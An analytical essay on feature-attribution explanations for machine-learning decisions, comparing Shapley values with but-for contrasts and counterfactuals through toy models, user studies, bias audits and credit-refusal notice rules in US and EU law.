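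Whether the missed payment's score should fall when the debt would also have been enough depends on what the scores are meant to measure. If they are shares of one decision, it makes sense for the score to fall, as it does with the Shapley value and the divided Deegan-Packel index. If they measure what the missed payment could do by itself, it makes sense for the score to stay the same, as it does with the original Deegan-Packel index.

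Biradar and colleagues tested their indices on models built to deceive SHAP, using data on 6,172 criminal defendants. The models relied on race for realistic cases and on two made-up features for unrealistic ones. SHAP ranked race first for 41.6% of the test cases, compared with 86.7% for the Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices and 94.6% for the responsibility index. The last figure is less impressive because the responsibility index often produces ties, and it also ranked each of the made-up features first for about 61% of the cases.

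### A high score for an irrelevant feature

Huang and Marques-Silva make a more serious charge against SHAP, that it can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. One of the examples in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* has four yes-or-no features. We can picture it as a light with a master switch and three ordinary switches, which comes on only if the master switch and exactly two of the others are on:

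| Ordinary switches on | Master switch off | Master switch on |
|---|---|---|
| none | dark | dark |
| one | dark | dark |
| two | dark | lit |
| three | dark | dark (actual case) |

All four switches are on, so the light is off. Turning off any one of the three ordinary switches would light it, so each of them is a minimal contrastive explanation by itself. The only minimal sufficient set consists of all three ordinary switches. The master switch is irrelevant because, with the other three on, the light stays off whether the master switch is on or off.

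Suppose that SHAP fills in absent features as if every switch were equally likely to be on or off. The Shapley values are −0.12 for each ordinary switch and 0.17 for the master switch, so the master switch has the largest score in absolute value. The master switch never settles whether the light is on, but it changes the chance that it is. With no switches known, the light has a 3/16 chance of being on, and learning that the master switch is on doubles this to 3/8.

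Huang and Marques-Silva argue that such scores can mislead people about which features matter, which would be unacceptable where safety is at stake. They prove that examples like this exist for every number of features from four up. In a 2023 follow-up, they extend the argument to models with more than two classes and features with more than two values. The proofs give lower bounds on the number of such functions, but these bounds shrink toward zero as a fraction of all possible functions as the number of features grows. The proofs also don't show how often trained models behave this way.

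### Two questions about the same light

A defender can reply that SHAP addresses a different question, namely why the output is 0 rather than the average of 3/16. The master switch has a positive score because it made the light more likely to be on, even though the light is off. The ordinary switches have negative scores because they made the light less likely to be on. Ranking the scores by absolute value hides this difference. The master switch's score also doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because the switch affects the output whenever exactly two of the other switches are on.

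Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate part of this reply. They warn that readers might take a positive score to mean that the master switch could help change the outcome, when no minimal change includes it. This is a good objection to using SHAP to decide which switch to flip, but a weaker one to using it to learn how each switch shifted the odds.

Attention to signs can't rescue every example, however. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give one with only two features and a numerical output:

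| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 (actual case) |

Only a change in feature 1 can move the output away from 1. Yet when all four rows are equally likely references, feature 1 gets a Shapley value of 0 and feature 2 gets 1/4.

Feature 1's attribution is zero because it is averaged over references. It is 1/2 compared with the top row, −1/2 compared with the second row, and 0 compared with each of the other two. The same kind of cancellation hid the importance of the hour in the bike-rental model. The second row is also the nearest case with a different output. If we use it as the only reference, feature 1 gets the whole difference of −1/2 and feature 2 gets 0.

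### Repairs that keep the Shapley formula

The critics now defend a modified form of the Shapley value. Létoffé and colleagues attribute the problem entirely to how SHAP measures the worth of a coalition. They propose a worth of 1 if the coalition guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't, and then apply the usual Shapley formula. Under this definition, each ordinary switch gets 1/3 and the master switch gets 0. In the two-feature example, feature 1 gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. In general, a feature gets 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

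In *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024), Létoffé, Huang and colleagues connect this with voting. In 1954, Shapley and Shubik defined a voter's power as the chance of being critical to a winning coalition. A sufficient set of features is like a winning coalition, and a feature is critical if the set would no longer be sufficient without it. Ordinary SHAP instead measures changes in an expected output, whether or not they determine the decision.

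The repair doesn't answer Kumar and colleagues' complaint about the beetle. A coalition guarantees long wings if it contains warmth and at least one mutation, so the scores are still 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* also proves that the scores are the same if a coalition is worth 1 whenever changing its features can alter the decision. So the repaired scores can't show whether a feature is necessary or sufficient, for the same reason that swapping "and" with "or" never changes the Shapley values.

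A repair that needs less computation runs ordinary SHAP on a yes-or-no question: whether the prediction is the same as in the actual case. Létoffé and colleagues tried this on six small decision trees from the earlier critique. In 43 of 112 cases, ordinary SHAP gave an irrelevant feature a larger score than a relevant one, while the modified version never did. But these trees had more than two classes. The repair can't correct the light example, because the output there is already yes-or-no.

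In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) show that the problem can also occur in models whose output varies continuously. They also compare SHAP with nuSHAP, a program that estimates the repaired scores, on eleven datasets. Their measure of how similarly the two rank features gives most weight to the top few and runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the same ranking. Its mean was 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 for census data on income and 0 for images of handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two sets of results, but this is hard to reconcile with the figure for the irises.

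Low overlap also doesn't show which ranking is better, since the two programs measure different things. In this comparison, nuSHAP counted a set of features as sufficient if no input in a sample matched the actual case on those features but had a different prediction. A set that passed this test may not be sufficient over all possible inputs.

A July 2026 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, accepts that Shapley attributions can assign importance misleadingly for some models, and notes that they depend heavily on how one measures a coalition's worth. The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* argues more generally that the lack of a definition of a perfect attribution is no reason to reject methods such as SHAP. That is a fair answer to critics who demand perfection, but Huang and Marques-Silva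 have a definite standard. Whether SHAP should meet it depends on whether the user wants to know what could change the decision.

### When counting and Shapley values agree

For users who do want to know that, we can compute a simple score by collecting several counterfactual explanations and counting how often each feature changes. Albini and colleagues adjust this count by dividing one point per counterfactual equally among the features it changes. They prove that, under one condition, these normalised counts are Shapley values.

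The condition requires every counterfactual to change only the features it needs to change. Returning any one or more of these features to their actual values must restore the original decision. The Shapley values explain the yes-or-no decision, using the counterfactuals as references.

The proof starts with a single counterfactual, which changes $c$ features, as the reference. In any ordering, the first of these features to join the coalition with its actual value restores the original decision, so it gets all the credit. Each of the $c$ features comes first in the same number of orderings, so each has a Shapley value of $1/c$. The unchanged features get zero. These values equal the normalised counts for that counterfactual, and averaging over all counterfactuals preserves the equality.

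For the beetle, there are two such counterfactuals:

| Reference beetle | Warmth | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cool, both mutations | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| warm, neither mutation | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| average | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The average matches the Deegan-Packel scores. It differs from the earlier Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 only because it uses different references. The earlier reference, a cool beetle with no mutations, changes more features than necessary. The average also depends on how often each counterfactual appears. If nine references in ten were cool beetles with both mutations, warmth would get 9/10.

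It is easy to confuse the minimal set of features a counterfactual needs to change with a minimal sufficient set. Albini and colleagues give a six-feature example in which the model outputs yes if feature 1 is present together with either feature 2 or both 3 and 4. They list {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4} as the minimal changes, but these are the minimal sufficient sets. Changing feature 1 alone reverses the decision, so the minimal changes are {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. With one counterfactual for each, the scores are 1/3 for features 1 and 2, 1/6 for features 3 and 4, and 0 for the other two.

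The theorem also applies to the light example, where if the three references each have a different ordinary switch off, those switches get 1/3 each and the master switch gets 0. With yes-or-no features, an irrelevant feature never gets credit if the references meet the condition. With features such as income, an irrelevant feature can still get credit, because a larger change in income might have made a second change unnecessary.

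Albini and colleagues extend the result to other indices, including the Banzhaf, Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel indices. Once we rescale the scores for each reference to add up to 1, all of these indices split the credit equally among the changed features. With references like these, the dispute about how to weight coalitions therefore matters much less, and the important choices are which counterfactuals to include and how often to count each one.

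Their experiments support this. They trained models on home-equity credit, Lending Club loans and census data, and explained 1,000 predictions. For each prediction they took the 100 nearest cases with the other decision, and then trimmed these to the changes they needed. They measured how similarly two methods ranked the features with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones:

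| Change to the method | Rank correlation before and after |
|---|---|
| normalise the counts | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| explain the decision instead of the probability, untrimmed references | 0.89 |
| explain the decision instead of the probability, trimmed references | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| trim the references, Shapley values | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| trim the references, counts | 0.03 to 0.77 |

Trimming the references affected the rankings far more than any other adjustment. It affected the counts most, because untrimmed counts include changes that made no difference to the prediction.

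Trimming a case to very few changes may make it less realistic. For example, a nearby real applicant might have lower debt and a longer employment record, while the trimmed version has only the lower debt. Albini and colleagues found that trimming made the suggested changes less plausible in the Lending Club data.

### Listing explanations without scores

If a decision has only a few minimal explanations, there is little reason to score them. "The wings would be normal if the beetle were cool, or if it had neither mutation" is as short as a list of three numbers. It also shows that warmth is necessary and that the mutations can replace each other.

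The list of minimal explanations can become far too long. Suppose a bank refuses applicants with at least five of ten warning signs, and an applicant has all ten. Any five signs form a minimal sufficient set, which gives 252 sets, and any six form a minimal contrastive explanation, which gives 210 explanations. The rule itself is the best summary here, but a complicated model may have no rule that can be stated so briefly. The list is much shorter for an applicant with exactly five signs. Removing any one of them would reverse the decision, so there are five minimal contrastive explanations with one feature each.

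When the list is long, someone has to choose which explanations to show. Biradar and colleagues mention work that bases this choice on the person's own preferences. Another option is to show the explanations with the fewest features. For the beetle, the shortest contrastive explanation is {warmth}, which Kumar and colleagues consider the best. But if the beetle carries only M1, {warmth} and {M1} are equally short, so length is no reason to prefer {warmth}.

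A bank that shows only a few explanations has some discretion in choosing them, which a fixed average would remove. It would have less discretion if it had to publish its selection rule in advance and tell each applicant how many explanations it left out.

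## Whether a summary should follow what people select

A published selection rule limits a bank's discretion, but someone still has to decide what the rule should select. The objection's fourth premise is that a sensible summary must respect the contrasts people find meaningful. This could mean that a summary should be short, or that its readers should determine what goes into it. A bank could accept the first demand without the second by always reporting the three features that most affected its model's output, whatever the applicant wanted to know.

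### The case for selection

An explanation fails if the person who receives it can't use it. For example, the applicant who asked how much the missed payment added on top of her debt could easily mistake the payment's Shapley value of 20 points for the answer, which is 30.

Unselected detail can also overwhelm people. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, in which participants were better at predicting the outputs of a transparent model with few features. But greater transparency made participants worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, compared no explanation with increasingly detailed ones. It concludes that concise explanations focused on relevant information are the most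 likely to reduce mental effort, though it also cites research in which explanations made no significant difference.

The argument from overload supports short explanations, but not any particular way to choose their contents. For example, a list of three Shapley values is easy to read but may not answer the reader's question.

### The case against selection

If readers choose what an explanation contains, they may keep what reassures them. Kumar and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Passi and Jackson observed a corporate data science team. At one meeting, managers decided that a model was useful because some of its most important features matched their business intuitions. Other features were counterintuitive, but a data scientist reminded the managers that models don't process data as people do. The managers therefore counted the intuitive features in the model's favour without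 counting the counterintuitive ones against it.

Doctors and nurses may be reassured in a similar way. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of cardiovascular healthcare professionals, many participants liked SHAP charts and felt that the charts matched clinical experience. One said of a blood marker in the chart, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Another admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. A match with experience is some evidence that a model works. But an explanation that left out whatever seemed odd would match experience even better, and it would hide faults that an expert could otherwise notice.

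These arguments are compatible if we separate choosing a question from choosing an answer. An applicant can choose to ask about the missed payment at her current level of debt, but the model determines the answer, which is 30 points. The danger is that someone will look at several answers and report only the welcome ones. Rational Shapley values have the same weakness because they choose references by their expected reward. The fourth premise is therefore more plausible as a claim about which comparisons to make than about which results to report.

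### Experiments with users

Early studies gave little reason to think that users get what they need from SHAP. Kumar and colleagues report that Kaur and others (2020) observed and surveyed data scientists who used the SHAP software. Many misunderstood what it showed but still relied on it to judge whether a model was ready for use. Weerts and others (2019) found no evidence that SHAP helped people assess whether predictions were correct, which is unsurprising because the calculation uses the model's outputs but not the true outcome.

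The April 2026 fraud-review study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues is a more controlled test. Five of its 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. Each explanation had the same layout, with a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". Only the way of filling in absent features varied. These are the results for five of the eight versions, as odds ratios:

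| Source of replacement values | Rated clear | More confident | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| one case with all values zero | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| one case with average values | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| a sample of all cases | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| generated cases with a target outcome | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| real cases with chosen model outputs | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

The clarity figures compare each version with the average rating, and the other figures compare each version with no explanation. No version reliably helped, but the standard errors for accuracy were around 0.2, so the study doesn't rule out moderate benefits or harms.

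The last two rows matter most for selection because both versions choose their references by outcome. Participants found the version in the last row confusing, even though its attributions were the most concentrated on a few features and differed most between cases on opposite sides of the decision. The version in the row above was about average in clarity and made participants more confident but not more accurate. A more specific contrast therefore doesn't guarantee a clearer or more useful explanation.

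Across all versions, participants tended to be less confident when the attributions were concentrated on fewer features. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues take this as evidence against the common assumption that selective explanations are easier to understand. But lower confidence isn't necessarily bad, since the explanations didn't improve accuracy. Participants also always saw four features, so the study didn't test shorter explanations.

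In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 participants each decide whether to accept or reject eight loan requests. The experiment compared decisions made with no AI, with an AI prediction alone, and with a prediction explained by similar examples, feature contributions, rules or counterfactuals. Feature-based explanations, which include SHAP, did not make decisions more accurate than the other kinds of assistance did. Participants found counterfactual explanations harder to understand, but these explanations improved overall accuracy. They also made participants rely more on the AI, with less mental effort, when its predictions were correct.

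This is some evidence for counterfactuals, and it shows that the explanation people find easiest to understand may not help them most. But people who follow a model more often when it is right will score better even if they are no better at spotting its errors. Cau and Spano are more cautious in their list of contributions, where they describe the gain in accuracy as potential. Earlier results are also mixed. Cau and Spano report that Wang and Yin (2022) compared feature-based, example-based and counterfactual explanations of predictions about reoffending. When users knew something about the subject, feature contributions met more of the researchers' criteria for a good explanation.

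None of these experiments separates the effect of averaging from the effects of display and length. Counterfactuals differ from feature contributions in all three respects. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues held display and length constant, but all their versions averaged over coalitions with Shapley's weights. Their results allow a rough comparison between one reference and many. Clarity ratings were almost the same for a single average case (1.17) and a sample of all cases (1.18). This suggests that averaging over references makes little difference to clarity, but the evidence is weak, partly because the two methods give identical attributions for a linear model.

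Researchers could test averaging over coalitions directly by showing two groups the same chart, with the same features and reference, but using Shapley values for one group and but-for contrasts for the other. Participants would predict what the model would do if one feature changed, and say how they would divide the total difference among the features. The first task favours but-for contrasts and the second favours Shapley values, so researchers would need both to avoid biasing the result.

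### Selecting from a complete list

A natural compromise is to calculate a full attribution and select from it later. The bank could store a number for every feature, show the applicant the largest few and give an auditor the whole list.

This works only if the stored numbers contain what each reader needs. The two banks described earlier have different refusal rules but identical Shapley values for an applicant with a missed payment, high debt and a new job. Clearing the missed payment would get her a loan at only one of them. She could not work out which bank she is dealing with from any selection of the Shapley values, because averaging removes that information.

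The compromise is more promising if the bank stores the model's output for every coalition. Three features produce only eight outputs, and anyone who has them can calculate but-for contrasts, Shapley values or interactions. For large models, the bank could store the outputs that matter most or run the model again when someone asks a question. Either way, selection has to come before averaging. Even a complete set of outputs covers only one choice of references, so a comparison with a different kind of applicant would require new calculations.

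Showing only the largest Shapley values is therefore different from selecting the relevant contrasts, because each value still averages all of a feature's contrasts, including those the reader would have left out. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under European data protection law, introduces SHAP as a method in which a higher value means that a feature is more relevant. On that reading, the largest values would be the best reasons to report, but leaving out the smaller values does not change how the others were calculated.

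A cut-off also gives great importance to how the bank divides its data into features. Add to the two-feature loan model a new job that always adds 7 points of risk and is unrelated to the other features:

| Feature | Debt recorded once | Debt recorded twice |
|---|---|---|
| missed payment | 20 | 23.3 |
| high debt | 15 | 5.8 |
| copy of high debt | – | 5.8 |
| new job | 7 | 7 |

If the bank gives two reasons and records the debt once, it names the missed payment and the debt. If it records the debt twice, the new job replaces the debt as a reason, even though the two debt entries add up to 11.7 points. (The second column uses conditional filling, as before.) Real lenders may well record several closely related measures of debt, so they should group such measures before applying a cut-off.

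The number of features shown can matter too. *φ-Table* (2025) uses SHAP to choose the most important features of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and then approximates the model's outputs with a small statistical table. Tables with five features were often much more accurate than those with three, and seven usually improved the fit further. But on two datasets the larger tables made the coefficients harder to interpret. These results concern a whole model rather than one prediction, but they show that a limit of three can leave out useful information.

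### Advice on changing a decision

The one-feature model from Kumar and colleagues that we met earlier shows why an attribution is not advice. Its output is

$$f(x)=2-(x-1)^2.$$

The values of $x$ in the population follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average output is 0 and the Shapley value equals the output itself:

| Value of $x$ | Output | Shapley value | How to raise the output |
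|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | raise $x$ |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | impossible |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | lower $x$ |

The person at $x=1$ might wrongly take this attribution as a reason to raise $x$. The problem also affects people who are not already at the maximum. The people in the other two rows have the same attribution, but one should raise $x$ and the other should lower it.

This example does not support the objection to averaging over coalitions, because a single feature has only one marginal contribution for each reference, so the only averaging is over references. The problem is that the attribution compares the person with the population, while advice requires a comparison with a better outcome that the person could reach. Comparing the person at $x=2$ with someone at $x=1$ gives an attribution of −1, which correctly shows that the person would gain 1 by moving to $x=1$.

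With more features, averaging over coalitions causes another problem that a better reference doesn't fix. Suppose again that the bank refuses applicants whose predicted risk is above 20%. If our applicant treats the debt's Shapley value of 15 points as the effect of paying it off, she will expect her risk to fall from 40% to only 25% and the bank to refuse her again. She might then decide not to pay off the debt, even though doing so would lower her predicted risk to 15% and get the loan approved.

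Good advice also depends on what the person can do. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) points out that methods for finding counterfactuals usually favour the smallest changes, although the person may find a small change harder than a large one. After a pilot with 20 crowd workers, the researchers ran a two-day study in which 41 people considered realistic credit applications. They used the results to develop a two-stage model of how people evaluate and choose between counterfactuals, and they argue that effort should be measured individually for each person.

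So the fourth premise holds in a fairly strong form for advice. The applicant's goal determines which outcomes are worth comparing, and her circumstances determine which changes are worth mentioning. Whether those changes would work still depends on the model.

### Audits

An auditor has a different reason to select contrasts. Consider a model that starts from a 5% risk and adds 20 points for a missed payment, 15 for high debt and 10 for a new job. It adds a further 30 points if the applicant has all three problems and is a woman. A woman with all three problems has a predicted risk of 80%. Compared with a man who has none of them, her Shapley values are:

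| Feature | Shapley value | But-for contrast |
|---|---|---|
| missed payment | 27.5 | 50 |
| high debt | 22.5 | 45 |
| new job | 17.5 | 40 |
| sex | 7.5 | 30 |

A man with the same three problems would have a risk of 50%, so the model adds 30 points because of her sex. The Shapley value for sex is only 7.5, because it divides the penalty equally among the four features that trigger it. A display of the three largest Shapley values would omit sex, and so would a display of the three largest but-for contrasts, because both select features by size. An auditor looking for discrimination should ask about sex wherever it ranks.

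In other cases, the average shows something the but-for contrast misses. Suppose another bank refuses everyone who has missed a payment and also refuses all women. A woman who has missed a payment would still be refused if only her sex were changed, so the but-for contrast for sex is zero. Relative to a man with no missed payment, sex and the missed payment each have a Shapley value of 1/2. The value for sex is above zero because the average includes the comparison between a man and a woman who have both paid on time, where the bank refuses only the woman.

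This is a good reason for an auditor to look beyond the contrasts that the applicant would find natural, but the auditor doesn't have to average them. The auditor could compare men and women who are otherwise identical, repeat this for many combinations of the other features and look at the largest differences. Because the comparisons stay separate, they can't cancel each other out. In the first example, this method would find the full 30-point penalty. In the second, it would find the refused women who have no missed payments.

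Shapley values may still help an auditor decide where to look first, especially when a model has hundreds of features. Kumar and colleagues accept that the values can inform an investigation, but doubt that they directly answer data scientists' specific questions, such as whether the data was processed incorrectly, whether the model is biased or relies on accidental patterns, and whether adding a feature would make it more accurate. A high attribution for an unexpected feature could prompt any of these questions, but to answer them, someone would have to examine the data, test the model on chosen cases or retrain it.

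### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders in the United States already have to select the reasons they give for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, those reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) *§ 1002.9 Notifications* adds that telling applicants only that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". It also does not allow a lender that uses a credit scoring system to leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

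These rules require the notice to be brief, but the applicant's interests don't determine what goes in it. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and the lender must disclose them even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, so a compliant notice can be poor advice.

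The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons under a credit scoring system. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 80 points and an applicant scores 50:

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
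|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| payment history | 20 | 30 | 10 | 45 | 25 |
| debt | 25 | 40 | 15 | 35 | 10 |
| length of residence | 5 | 12 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| total | 50 | 82 | 32 | 90 | 40 |

Debt is the main reason under the first method and payment history under the second. The applicant presumably wants to know why she did not pass, so the first method seems closer to her question, but the lender may use either.

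Both methods are also equivalent to Shapley values in this case. If a score is a sum of separate points $g_i(x_i)$ for each factor, and absent features take values from a group $D$ by marginal filling, then

$$\phi_i=g_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}_{r\sim D}[g_i(r_i)].$$

This is the applicant's score on the factor minus the group's average, which is the negative of the shortfall. The objection to averaging over coalitions doesn't apply here, because the model is additive. But when a model's features interact, a factor has no separate score to compare with an average. The commentary accepts other methods that give substantially similar results, but it doesn't explain how to judge similarity for such a model.

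The commentary departs from ranked shares in one situation, requiring a lender that automatically refuses applicants because of a particular factor, such as bankruptcy, to name that factor. The commentary also distinguishes the reasons for a refusal from the reasons for a low credit score. Another law requires lenders to disclose up to four key factors, or five in some cases, behind a credit score they used, but disclosing them doesn't satisfy the duty to explain the refusal. This distinction resembles the one between attributing a predicted probability and explaining the decision based on it.

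These notice rules remain in force, although amendments to other parts of Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. The amendments, issued in April, removed a test for unintentional discrimination and changed the rules on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes, according to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy organisation that opposes the amendments, confirms in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that they left the rules on refusal notices unchanged. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the agency withdrew a 2022 circular on refusal notices and complex algorithms in May 2025, so lenders have less guidance on complex models than before.

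European law puts more emphasis on what would have changed the result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a mobile phone operator's refusal to give a customer a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" required by the General Data Protection Regulation. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested that she was creditworthy.

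The Court held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court added that, for this kind of profiling, the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

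That suggestion is closer to a but-for contrast than to a Shapley value. The bank in our example could tell the applicant that her predicted risk would have been 10% without the missed payment and 15% with low debt, and that it would have approved the loan in either case. A list giving 20 points to one feature and 15 to the other doesn't contain this information. But the Court wrote only that the national court "could" accept such an explanation, and did not require counterfactuals or rule out attributions.

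The judgment also limits how far a company can tailor an explanation to what the person most wants to hear. The explanation must let the person understand which of their personal data the company used, and its main purpose is to let them express their view and contest the decision. The woman with the 80% risk might ask only how to get the loan, and a helpful answer would be to clear the missed payment. But to contest the refusal, she would also need to know that the model had used her sex.
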